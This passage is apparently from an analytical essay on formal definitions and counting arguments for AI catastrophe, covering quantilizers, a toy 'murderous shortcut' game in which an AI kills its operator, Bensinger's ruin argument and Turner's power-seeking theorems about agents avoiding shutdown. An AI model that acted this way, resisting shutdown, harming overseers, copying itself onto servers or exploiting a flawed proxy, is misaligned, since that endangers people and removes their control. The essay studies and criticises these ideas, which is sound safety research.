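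Marklund and colleagues mention that this can happen on their grid if the marker starts near the hated square and people tend to make things worse, which makes the baseline value negative. If the baseline is −7.8, the threshold for a 0.5-catastrophe is −3.9, so an agent that improved the expected return from −7.8 to −5 would count as 0.5-catastrophic. Greaves's formula has the same problem for someone who expects humanity's future to be worse than extinction.

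Marklund and colleagues call their case contrived and expect the baseline to be higher in realistic examples. But a low baseline can be a problem even when it is above the orthogonal value. Suppose the player's city is worth 100 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. If one company doesn't deploy its agent, a rival will deploy another that leaves the city a 2% chance of survival, so the baseline is 2. If the first company's agent would leave a 3% chance, its expected value is 3, which is above the baseline. Without the rival, the baseline would be 100 and the same agent would be 0.97-catastrophic. The lower baseline may be right for judging the company's decision, but comparing the agent with it doesn't show that the city will probably be destroyed.

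The discount factor also affects the result. Suppose an agent flattens the city and the player takes 20 steps to rebuild it, with nothing of value in the meantime. The player loses 88% of the gap with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 18% with a factor of 0.99. Greaves made permanence a separate condition for existential catastrophe, whereas here the importance of a temporary loss depends on how heavily the designer discounts the future.

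### Expected performance and actual events

The definition applies to an agent's expected performance before the outcome is known. An asteroid that would have struck anyway is part of the baseline, so it doesn't make the agent's performance catastrophic, however much it destroys.

Suppose again that the player's city is worth 100 without an agent. One agent has a 99% chance of raising the city's value to 110 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0. The agent's expected performance is 108.9, which isn't catastrophic to any degree, even if the city is destroyed. Another agent has a 60% chance of destroying the city and otherwise leaves it alone. This agent's performance is 0.6-catastrophic, even if the city survives.

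The same question came up on the discussion site LessWrong, in the comments on *existential risk and existential hope definitions*. One of its definitions, like Greaves's, requires the loss of most expected value. A commenter pointed out that if an event has a high probability P of making humanity extinct, a proportion P of all future expected value is lost at that point, even if everyone survives. By that standard, a sufficiently near miss is a catastrophe. This may suit a regulator deciding whether someone should have taken a risk, but a historian would probably want to distinguish a near miss from an extinction.

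Expected performance also averages over what the designer might want. Marklund and colleagues use the uncertainty of the designer, or of a third party, because they want to evaluate the agent's own beliefs too. If they used the agent's uncertainty, an overconfident agent could count as safe just because it was sure it had understood its instructions. But even with the right probabilities, a high average can include a disastrous outcome. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the player wants towers and a 20% chance that they want gardens. If an agent covers the whole site with towers, the city is worth 120 to a player who wants towers and 0 to one who wants gardens. The agent's expected performance is 96, so by this definition it is only 0.04-catastrophic, although a player who wanted gardens would lose everything.

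## How many of the possible plans are catastrophic?

Marklund and colleagues judge an agent by its expected performance, which depends on the plans it is likely to choose. We can't say what share of the available plans are catastrophic until we decide what to count and how much weight to give each item. Until then, we can't claim that nearly all plans are harmless, which might suggest that only a very unlucky agent would choose a catastrophic one.

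Suppose the tea robot's room is three squares long and two squares wide. The robot, the vase and the table are in one row, and the other row is empty. As before, the robot can stay still or move in one of four directions at each step, but walking into a wall leaves it where it is.

| What we count | Number | Share in which the vase breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (tea delivered or not, vase whole or not) | 4 | 50% |
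| Policies with one action for each square | 15,625 | 21% |
| Ten-step plans | 9,765,625 | 74% |
| Ten-step plans that reach the table | 3,464,804 | 93% |

Most of the policies are harmless because the robot hardly moves. Three of the five actions leave it on its starting square, and a policy that selects one of them there repeats it at every step. A ten-step plan can use a different action at each step, so the robot usually walks into the vase eventually. The plans that reach the table break the vase most often, because the shortest route goes through it.

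### A trillion plans

Now suppose a more dangerous machine can take any of 10 actions at each of 12 steps, which gives it 10¹² plans. It causes a catastrophe only if it carries out one particular sequence of eight actions without interruption. The sequence can start at any of the first five steps, and the other four actions can be anything, so 5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 plans contain it, or 5 in every 100 million. (This assumes that the sequence can't overlap itself, as a run of identical actions could.)

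Suppose also that 100,000 of the plans achieve some ambitious goal, such as curing a disease, and that all 50,000 catastrophic plans are among them. A machine that chose at random from all its plans would almost never cause a catastrophe, but one that chose at random from the plans that achieve the goal would do so half the time.

The share also depends on how long the plans are. If they had 100 million steps instead of 12, a random plan would have about a 63% chance of containing the fatal sequence. The share depends on how we describe the actions too. At least two of the ten actions play no part in the fatal sequence. If we describe one of them in more detail, so that it becomes 91 separate actions, the machine has 100 actions and the catastrophic share of its 12-step plans falls to 5 in 10¹⁶. The share falls even though the machine can't do anything new, because it depends on the description,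 as does the number of ways a vase could shatter.

### The density of bad policies

Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Bad-Policy Density*, defined a share of this kind for policies. They wanted to measure how hard an environment is for a machine that learns by trial and error, but we can use the same formula for catastrophes:

bad-policy density = (number of deterministic policies with a value of τ or less) / (number of deterministic policies)

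A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Its value is its expected return from the starting state, and τ is a threshold. This definition is another template, because someone has to supply the reward function and τ. If τ marks the point where performance becomes catastrophic, the density is the share of policies that are catastrophic.

One of the test environments was a row of states along which an agent could move left or right, with a reward of 1 for moving right at the far end. In a hard version, moving right anywhere else carried a penalty of 0.2 and moving left gave a reward of 0.05, so the immediate rewards led the agent away from the reward of 1. In an easier version, moving left gave a reward of 0.5 and moving right elsewhere carried no penalty. Abel and colleagues calculated the value of every policy. As they raised τ, the density of bad policies rose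 sharply in the hard version and more gradually in the easier one.

They also used a four-by-three grid containing a wall, a goal worth 1 and a lava pit worth −1. The grid has 4,194,304 policies, so they estimated the density from a random sample of 500. When the agent's moves were reliable, almost no policies counted as bad at lower values of τ, because few policies lead into the lava. Once τ was high enough to require reaching the goal promptly, nearly all of them counted as bad. The density therefore depends heavily on whether τ is meant to detect disaster or just slowness or failure in reaching the goal.

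Abel and colleagues then replaced the lava with an empty square. With reliable moves, very few policies reached the goal, so the density rose quickly as soon as τ passed 0. The grid without lava looked harder overall than the one with it, mainly because removing the lava removed the lowest values from the range. This is a problem for catastrophe thresholds set at a fixed fraction of the distance between the worst and best results, because making an environment safer can increase the share of policies that fall below the threshold.

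Sampling also works badly when catastrophes are rare. If 5 in 100 million policies were catastrophic, a sample of 500 would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including even one. Abel and colleagues warn that estimates of very small or very large densities will probably come out as exactly 0 or 1.

An exact calculation avoids this problem but can take far too long. Abel and colleagues prove that calculating the density is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also give fast solutions to many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of those problems is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. They imagine an environment with one state for each number, where the agent either collects the number or leaves it. Each policy then makes a selection from the list, and its value depends on the total it collects. Anyone who could quickly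 count the policies just below and just above the target could therefore tell whether any selection adds up to it.

Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, studied how to count the action sequences that achieve a stated goal. In their example, a researcher has to wake up, travel to a conference and give a talk, and getting ready first is optional. There are two successful plans, and half of them include getting ready. The same calculation for a dangerous action would give the share of successful plans that involve it.

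Speck and colleagues show that counting plans, even plans of limited length, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists think are much harder than finding a single solution. Deciding whether a given share of the plans contain a particular action is probably harder still. Deciding whether the action occurs in some successful plans but not all is easier, though still NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case, and many individual problems are manageable. Speck and colleagues built a tool that translates a planning task into a logical formula with exactly one solution for each plan, then counts the solutions. They gave it half an hour on each of 1,094 standard tasks, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels. When they allowed plans up to 1.5 times as long as a known reference length, the tool counted all the plans for 170 tasks. At least one task had more than 10²¹ plans.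 But these tasks have completely specified rules, and nobody has a comparable description of a hospital or an economy.

### Quantilizers

A designer who can't count the catastrophic plans may still be able to limit how often a machine chooses one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a type of agent called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a trusted probability distribution over actions or plans, such as how likely a person would be to choose each one. The agent ranks the plans by how well it expects them to achieve its goal, takes the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random.

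If q is 0.1, the plans in the top fraction have a total probability of 0.1 under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer always picks one of them, so their probabilities now add up to 1, and each is ten times as likely as before. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent picked directly from the trusted distribution. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, so the designer doesn't have to specify what the harm is.

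We can apply this limit to the machine with a trillion plans. Suppose the trusted distribution gives every plan the same probability, and the successful plans rank above the rest.

| q | Plans in the top fraction | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | at most 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | at most 1 in 2 | certain |

The first quantilizer is fairly safe, but only because it hardly ever succeeds. If we ran it until it succeeded, that success would be a catastrophe half the time, because a uniform distribution makes each harmless successful plan as likely as each catastrophic one.

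Weighting the same plans by how likely people would be to choose them could separate the harmless successful plans from the catastrophic ones. Suppose people would choose a harmless successful plan with probability 1 in 1,000 and a catastrophic plan with probability 1 in a billion. A quantilizer with q set to 1 in 1,000 would then almost always succeed, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would be at most 1 in a million.

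MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce the number of people with cancer. It could do so by giving them some other fatal illness, and a badly specified goal might rank that plan highly. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose the plan if the trusted distribution gives it a very low probability. Building a second machine that pursues the goal without limits might also be very effective, but a quantilizer will probably avoid doing so if people would rarely do it.

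Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, no other method does better if the designer knows nothing about the true losses except that the trusted distribution keeps the expected loss within some limit. A designer who knows more might improve on a quantilizer, for example by ruling out a particular dangerous action.

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many separate choices. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the machine with 10 actions quantilizes each of its 12 steps separately, with q at 0.1. If the 10 actions are equally likely, the top tenth contains only the best-ranked action, so the machine takes that action every time. The limit on harm increases by a factor of 10 at each step, or 10¹² overall, so it gives no protection. The limit is useful only if the quantilizer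 chooses a whole plan at once, which may be impossible if people keep giving the machine new tasks.

### The murderous shortcut

In the worked count, we assumed that half the successful plans were catastrophic. A toy model called the murderous shortcut game shows how a very unlikely action can appear in most of the successful plans.

An AI has to build a tower out of N toy bricks while a human operator watches. At each step it can place a normal brick, place a wobbly brick, do nothing, or press a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. It fails if it doesn't place a brick at every step. At each step, the AI has a 1/4 chance of placing a normal brick and a 1/4 chance of placing a wobbly one. Safety training has reduced the probability of pressing the button to p = 10⁻²⁰, and the AI does nothing the rest of the time. We then consider only the sequences that build the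 tower, as a quantilizer would if its top fraction consisted of exactly those sequences.

In one version of the game, both kinds of brick are equally good. At each step the AI can succeed without killing anyone with probability 1/2, and pressing the button adds only p to this. The chance that the operator survives, given that the AI completes the tower, is

1 / (1 + 2p)ᴺ

This stays above one half until the tower has about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bricks. The killing doesn't make the rest of the task easier, so ordinary safety training is enough for any tower someone might actually want.

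In the other version, the operator is clumsy and will knock the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. Once he is dead, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones. The chance that he survives is now

1 / (1 + 4p((2 + 4p)ᴺ − 1)/(1 + 4p))

which is very close to 1/(1 + 4p·2ᴺ) for a tower of any height. With 64 bricks he still has a better than even chance of surviving, but with 65 he will probably die. With 75 bricks the chance that the AI kills him is about 99.9%.

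This happens because killing the operator doubles the number of acceptable bricks at every later step. For a tower of 75 bricks, only one successful sequence leaves him alive, the one with 75 normal bricks. If the AI kills him at the first step, each of the other 74 bricks can be either kind, which gives about 1.9 × 10²² sequences. Each is extremely unlikely, but together they are far more likely than the single harmless one. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce p to about 1 in 4 × 10³⁰¹ to keep the chance of murder below one half.

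The same thing could happen with any action that gives an agent more options later, for long enough, such as copying itself onto a thousand servers. Each extra option multiplies the number of ways to finish the task. As the task gets longer, the odds that a successful plan includes the action therefore grow exponentially, and the share of successful plans that include it approaches 100%.

But the effect reverses if the operator steadies the tower as long as he is alive, so that wobbly bricks are acceptable only if the AI *doesn't* kill him. The chance of murder then stays at about 4 in 10²⁰ however tall the tower is. Real projects usually depend on many people who supply parts, repair machines and grant permission, and an agent that harmed them might lose far more options than it gained. Whether long tasks favour catastrophic plans depends on whether the agent can still do more with people's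 help than without it, so a machine that had already replaced most of that help would be more dangerous.

The model leaves out how the AI's goals and training affect which plans it finds, and whether anyone is supervising it. A supervisor who stopped the AI after one missed or suspicious brick would change which plans succeed.

### Random plans that succeed

Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a much bolder claim about real plans. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as inventing a way to run a detailed simulation of a human brain quickly on a computer. He thinks carrying out the plan would "kill all humans, with very high probability".

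Bensinger argues that a task this hard usually requires knowledge and abilities that would also be enough for many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also includes gathering resources and removing threats. People might be threats, since they could build a rival machine, and their bodies, food, water and air are resources that the machine could use for something else. Bensinger claims only that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal, not that all of them are.

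These reasons show how a successful plan could be lethal, but not what share of successful plans are. One commenter didn't see why lethal plans would dominate the successful ones when simpler plans get more weight, and guessed that Bensinger might be assuming that lethal plans have more variations that also work. The murderous shortcut game shows how that could happen, but also that it depends on whether killing people makes the rest of the task easier.

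Weighting plans by length doesn't settle how many are catastrophic either. If a language has 100 symbols and each extra symbol makes a plan 100 times less likely, adding a 12-symbol instruction makes the plan 10²⁴ times less likely, whether the instruction is to protect people or to attack them. Much of the answer therefore depends on what short plans with neither instruction would do to people, and nobody has a way to survey such plans.

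Even if most successful plans were lethal, a real AI's plan might not resemble a random draw from them. Bensinger expects current methods to produce something closer to a random plan than to one devised by a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he admits that neither is a particularly good approximation. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected that the usual method of training neural networks doesn't pick at random from all the networks that perform well. He also pointed out that any method of generating plans can be described as random sampling with some set of weights. Anyone arguing for doom therefore has to specify the weights and how they differ from those that human learning produces.

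In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued, without assuming random plans, that human plans have unusual features that come from our biology and culture. Artificial networks will lack these features, the argument goes, so their plans will differ from ours much more than two people's plans differ from each other. Another replied that language models learn mostly from human writing and develop internal representations similar to ours. A third proposed asking an AI to predict how a human would do the task and then following that plan, which would mean choosing from a very different set of plans. These replies weaken the case for treating an AI's plans as random, but an AI later trained by trial and error on increasingly difficult tasks might move away from human plans.

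Turner makes a more general objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He distinguishes Bensinger's claim, which is about most successful plans, from the claim that most *goals* would lead an AI to do similar things, such as seeking power. He argues that both claims depend on the AI's "psychology", meaning anything that affects how it chooses its next action. A uniform or length-weighted distribution over plans already assumes something about how the AI chooses.

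Turner thinks that the facts about the world determine the *alignment tax*, his term for how much less likely the AI is to succeed if it considers only safe plans. If there is no safe way to do a task, as with torturing everyone forever, the task itself is dangerous. If safe plans work just as well as dangerous ones, any danger comes from how the AI chooses among them.

The alignment tax can be very different from the catastrophic share. In the worked count, half the successful plans are catastrophic, but the tax is zero if the harmless ones work just as reliably. Suppose instead that a machine has a million safe plans, each with a 1% chance of working, and one catastrophic plan that is certain to work. The catastrophic share is about 1 in a million, but the tax is 99 percentage points. A machine that chose plans only by their chance of success would choose the catastrophic one.

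One commenter defended counting with a comparison to gas. Two equal containers are joined by an open sliding door, and you want to shut the door with nearly all the gas on the left. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door fast enough could do this in principle, but you will fail. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles put nearly all of them on one side. With only 100 particles, the chance of finding all of them on the left is about 1 in 10³⁰. The commenter thought the share of lethal programs might explain an AI disaster in the same way, but took no firm position.

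The comparison works for gas because the particles move regardless of where anyone wants them. But developers choose the training data, reward some behaviour and test the results, so an AI's plans aren't independent of what people want. How far this helps depends on how well those methods still work on tasks much harder than the ones used in training. Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the set of programs rather than the way we choose from it. He does accept that a weaker claim might be true, namely that optimising an AI hard for success could by default lead it to select dangerous plans, largely because so many of the plans are unsafe.

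## Would a capable agent choose a catastrophic plan under most goals?

In 2020, several years before he objected to counting plans, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A policy is optimal for a goal if no other policy achieves that goal better. Turner calls a goal aligned if all its optimal policies do what people want, counting only policies that stay optimal as the agent cares more about the future. Which goals count as unaligned therefore depends on human values, but "catastrophe" here means an objective catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike.

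The conjecture rests on two claims:

1. As long as people still control the future, they can still get a reasonable amount of what they want in the long run.
2. Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control away only if this gives it more power to pursue its own goal.

To explain why one agent's power comes at another's expense, Turner imagines Ogre and Giant, who each want only to be powerful. Their goals have the same form, but they still compete, because most of what Ogre might want to do takes resources that Giant is keeping for himself. Few agents want power for its own sake, but Turner thinks the same competition arises whenever agents need the same resources to achieve their goals.

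He allows for exceptions. If doing nothing is the only optimal policy for a goal, the goal is unaligned but harmless. A goal that values harming people leads to catastrophe directly, whether or not gaining power would help achieve it. An AI could also mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war without seeking power. Whether doing nothing is harmless depends on the agent's job. One commenter noted that giving an asteroid-defence system the goal of doing nothing could be catastrophic.

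Another commenter objected that the conjecture, as worded, doesn't imply that an agent with no incentive to seek power would be safe. People teleported to the Moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would live if they had some. The agent's safety would follow only from the stronger claim that few unaligned goals lead to catastrophe for reasons other than an incentive to seek power.

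### A fork with three endings

Nobody has proved the conjecture, but there are theorems about part of it, namely whether most goals make power worth seeking.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, its owner switches it off for good. If it turns right, it reaches a hall with doors to a workshop and a garden, and it can stay in either one forever. The robot cares only about where it ends up, and its goal assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three endings in one of six possible orders.

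| Switched off | Workshop | Garden | Best turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Turning right is best for four of the six goals. Swapping the rewards for "switched off" and "workshop" turns any goal that favours left into one that favours right. Each swap produces a different goal, so at least as many goals favour right as left. The other two goals favour right because they reward the garden most.

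Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this argument. A *permutation* of a reward function gives the same rewards to different states. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, then under the theorems' other conditions, every reward function satisfies

number of permutations that favour right ≥ number of permutations that favour left

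If the robot had 999 other permanent endings to choose from and no two rewards were equal, being switched off would earn the most reward under only one in 1,000 permutations of the rewards. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid being shut down. Their example is the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open, so staying alive is better under most reward functions.

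Keeping options open usually gives an agent more POWER, which is roughly the average utility it can attain. But the choice with the most POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. Suppose one road leads to a hub from which a traveller can reach any of three towns, and a shorter road leads to only two of them. If the reward for each town is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the hub has a POWER of 3/4, against 2/3 for the shorter road. The hub is the better choice only if the third town has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues make the same point using an example with the same figures.

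Seeking power can be harmless. Breaking a vase removes options, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. A robot with a typical goal would therefore leave the vase alone for a while, even if its goal had nothing to do with vases.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems cover environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They assume that the agent follows an optimal policy and that its goal rewards states rather than whole histories. The assumption about rewards normally excludes the shoelace agent. Turner has said that agents with goals drawn evenly from all utility functions over whole histories might not tend to seek power.

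The agent also has to care about the future. If the robot at the fork cared only about its next step, it would compare the reward for being switched off with the reward for standing in the hall. If the rewards for all states are drawn from the same distribution, either could be higher.

The result also depends on which endings we distinguish. Suppose the owner lets the robot choose any of 1,000 positions in which to be switched off. If the goal can give each position a different reward, turning left, which leads to being switched off, has 1,000 possible endings, while turning right has only two. Most permutations therefore favour being switched off. Treating the 1,000 positions as one ending, because nobody cares how a switched-off robot is standing, requires a judgement about which goals matter.

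"Most" here means most permutations, counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer who wants the robot to switch itself off can choose one of the two goals that favour turning left. The theorem still applies to the permutations of that goal, but it can't be used to predict what this robot will do.

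Even if the robot seeks power, it might not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when, or why, power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power. An agent could acquire a lot of information without taking anything from anyone, but it might have to take land or electricity from someone else. A theorem that counts all of these as power therefore doesn't show how often seeking power leads to catastrophe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges.

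In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They found that many ways of making decisions are *retargetable*, which roughly means that a change of goal can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. Retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. For example, suppose the robot at the fork chooses at random between endings with a reward of at least 2. Under the two permutations that give 1 to being switched off, it always turns right. Under the other four, it is equally likely to turn either way. So it still tends to avoid being switched off, even though it isn't maximising anything. The argument wouldn't apply to a robot that turned left whatever its goal, because that robot wouldn't be retargetable.

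### Turner's change of mind

This is harder to apply to trained systems. Developers use rewards to adjust a neural network during training, but the network may learn a different goal from the one they rewarded, or no long-term goal at all. A network that starts with random settings and trains on an arbitrary reward may get stuck long before it can plan. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent will seek power only if it plans, cares about results far enough ahead to use that power, and has a realistic way to get it.

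Turner at first defended the study of optimal policies against this kind of objection. He argued that we can rule out some behaviour by a very capable agent without knowing exactly what it will do. For example, someone who can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game can still be confident that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that being switched off is bad for most goals, a smarter agent can too.

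He later decided that a critic had been right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided. He considered his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about an agent's internal goals and the plans it considers, not about the reward function its developers use. The Kasparov argument still seems to apply to an agent that plans towards a long-term goal, but we would need evidence that training produces such agents.

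### How much information does a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers goals that come from a designer rather than a random draw. The designer gives the agent as much information as they can about what they want, and the agent optimises the resulting proxy. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. It can come from a hand-written formula or from a neural network that has learned to predict people's choices.

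Random or simple behaviour is safe under the paper's conditions, as with the untrained robot that falls over. Danger arises when an agent understands the world well and optimises a proxy that contains too little information. The paper's Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the amount of information a safe proxy needs:

I ≥ (1/p) × [T·log₂(T/m) + (1 − T)·log₂((1 − T)/(1 − m))]

I is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the designer's true preferences. T is the safety threshold, and m is half a standard deviation above the primordial value, which is the result of optimising an unrelated goal. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. In the formula, p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

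Suppose the threshold is 0.5, m is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The part in square brackets is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

We divide this by one in a million, so a safe proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

The paper explains the multiplication with a simplified model. Suppose each outcome belongs to one of a million lists, and only one list turns out to be attainable. The designer has to specify the proxy without knowing which one. The agent then learns which list is attainable and picks the outcome on it with the highest proxy score. If only 1% of outcomes are safe, an uninformed proxy has a 1% chance of ranking a safe one highest. Raising this chance to 50% takes about 2.33 bits per list, and the designer has to do this for all one million lists.

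A person's choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so 2.33 million bits require at least 2.33 million choices. Making that many choices is a lot of work, but the information comes to less than 300 kilobytes, about as much text as a short novel. The paper gives a much larger estimate for its coding agent. It suggests that describing one outcome, including all the future prompts and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to provide for millions or billions of outcomes.

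That estimate seems too high for many cases, because the square brackets measure how hard it is to find *some* safe outcome, not how hard it is to describe a particular one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, however long its full description would be. The requirement reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They might be that rare if nearly every arrangement of the world's atoms is useless to people, but the conclusion then depends on that claim about how rare they are.

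### When preferences generalise

Theorem 1 also assumes that the rewards for different outcomes are independent, so knowing how the designer feels about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under this assumption, a designer who told the agent that poisoning everyone on a Monday would be terrible would have to tell it separately that doing so on a Tuesday would be too. People's preferences aren't independent in this way, and the paper acknowledges this limitation.

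Theorem 2 relaxes the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent between groups. All the poisonings can now go into one group, so the agent needs to learn about them only once. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

Grouping outcomes can greatly lower the minimum. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Each group then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. The paper argues that grouping is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same circumstances. If every outcome in a group is attainable whenever any of them is, the group is no more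 likely to be attainable than a single outcome, and the minimum stays at 2.33 million bits.

The truth is probably in between. If a city is attainable, the same city with one more tree usually is too, which supports the paper. But people might count many very different futures as equally good, and an agent that couldn't reach one might reach another. For example, the group of futures in which the agent leaves things much as they are might almost always be attainable. In that case, p would be close to 1 and the minimum would be only about 2.3 bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out that a proxy containing 3 bits was safe, though it wouldn't show that it was.

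### Some optimisation can help

The paper's last theorem, which it calls *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns agents that optimise less strongly. The agent starts with the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the designer's preferences, and gives them equal probability. It then shifts probability towards those with higher proxy scores, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from where it started. The new probability of a policy is proportional to

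e^(λ × proxy score)

where λ measures the optimisation pressure. At a λ of 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ increases it concentrates on the policy with the highest score.

Suppose there are 1,000 such policies. Of these, 899 have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.5, and 100 have a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.8. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy, so it has a proxy score of 2 but a true value of 0.

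| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of the catastrophic policy | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 2.5 | 6.6% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.004 |

Moderate pressure makes the agent more useful, but a large amount makes it choose the catastrophic policy almost every time. If some of the starting policies might turn out better than others, the theorem guarantees that some proxy and some level of pressure will improve on them, however little information the designer can provide. It doesn't show how to find the right level or how large the improvement will be.

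The theorem also concerns expected value, which can rise along with the risk of catastrophe. In the table, increasing the pressure from 0 to 2.5 raises expected value by about a fifth but makes the catastrophic policy 65 times as likely. A designer who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe should use much less pressure, or none.

This differs from the case of the robot that sought power merely by choosing a good enough ending, because that robot chose among all the acceptable endings, with no preference for those people would trust. Goldilocks' Law keeps the agent close to policies that are fairly safe to begin with, and quantilizers work in a similar way. An agent with modest aims can still be dangerous if it searches through every possible way of achieving them.

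### One wrong value out of four

Cross and colleagues ask whether researchers could reject every catastrophic goal by testing how closely an agent's values match human ones. In their model, an agent with more optimising power puts more probability on the states it values most, and a catastrophic goal eventually drives human value to its minimum. The forum post whose definition has two blanks informally presents this paper, so the two aren't independent sources.

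The paper's simplest model has a finite number of states, and the researchers can guarantee that the agent misjudges no more than a fraction β of them. If people don't consider any state perfect, a catastrophic goal can pass this test exactly when

β ≥ 1 / (number of states)

A single error in an agent's values is therefore enough to make a catastrophe likely. In the railway example, suppose an agent agrees with people about the three harmless settings (0.9, 0.7 and 0.4) but values the crash at 1.0 instead of 0. If it starts with an equal chance of choosing each setting, and its probabilities shift as they do under Goldilocks' Law, the chance of a crash rises from 25% to about 70% at a pressure of 10 and to more than 99.99% at a pressure of 100. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and the researchers would have to get the agent's value for every one of them right.

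If people consider some states perfect, the test can be a little looser. The agent would have to misjudge all of those states as well as the terrible one; otherwise it might choose a perfect one.

Cross and colleagues also consider a world with continuously many states, such as the possible positions of a set of atoms. However small and rare the researchers make ordinary errors, some catastrophic goal still passes the test. One such goal is the human value function with a very narrow spike added at the worst state, so that the agent considers that state the best. If the spike covered a billionth of the possible states, a million random checks would have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

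A guarantee that the agent's values are close to human values in every state would rule out such spikes. If the two never differed by more than 0.1, and the best state was worth 1 to people, the agent's favourite state would be worth at least 0.8 to them. But a spike can be arbitrarily narrow, so no number of random checks could provide that guarantee.

In the last model, the agent cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. Suppose a restaurant can serve 100 meals with a customer satisfaction of 0, or 70 meals with a satisfaction of 70. Its owners count satisfaction twice as heavily as meals, so they value these options at 100 and 210. An agent that counts meals three times as heavily as satisfaction values them at 300 and 280, so it chooses the first option. An empty restaurant would be even worse for the owners, but the agent would never choose that, because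 it could do better on both measures.

More generally, the paper shows that an agent of this kind can reduce human value to the lowest level found in any efficient option. An option is efficient if nobody can get more of one thing without giving up some of another. Whether the result is catastrophic depends on what the efficient options are. An agent that cares about both music and people might still choose an option with plenty of music and no people, if that option is efficient.

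These results show that catastrophic goals can pass a test, but not that they are likely to. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the goal with the spike as not particularly natural. They expect the most natural goals that pass a strong test to be well aligned.

### Does counting goals predict what training produces?

In 2024 Pope, who had objected to treating an AI's plans as random, and another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, argued that counting possible goals is a poor guide to which ones training produces. They pointed out that the same kind of reasoning gives the wrong answer about ordinary machine learning. Suppose a network must decide whether each of 20 pictures shows a cat, and its developers give it the answers for 10. There are 1,024 ways to label the other 10, and only one is entirely right. If all of them were equally likely, the network would get about half of the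 new pictures right. Trained networks usually do much better, so training clearly doesn't make every labeling that fits the data equally likely.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers that "a trained agent will probably seek power" directly from "most permutations favour power". It is also relevant to the independence assumption in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. If knowing the answer for one picture didn't help predict the answer for the next, no network could learn to recognise cats. The success of machine learning is evidence that networks can generalise about at least some of the things people care about.

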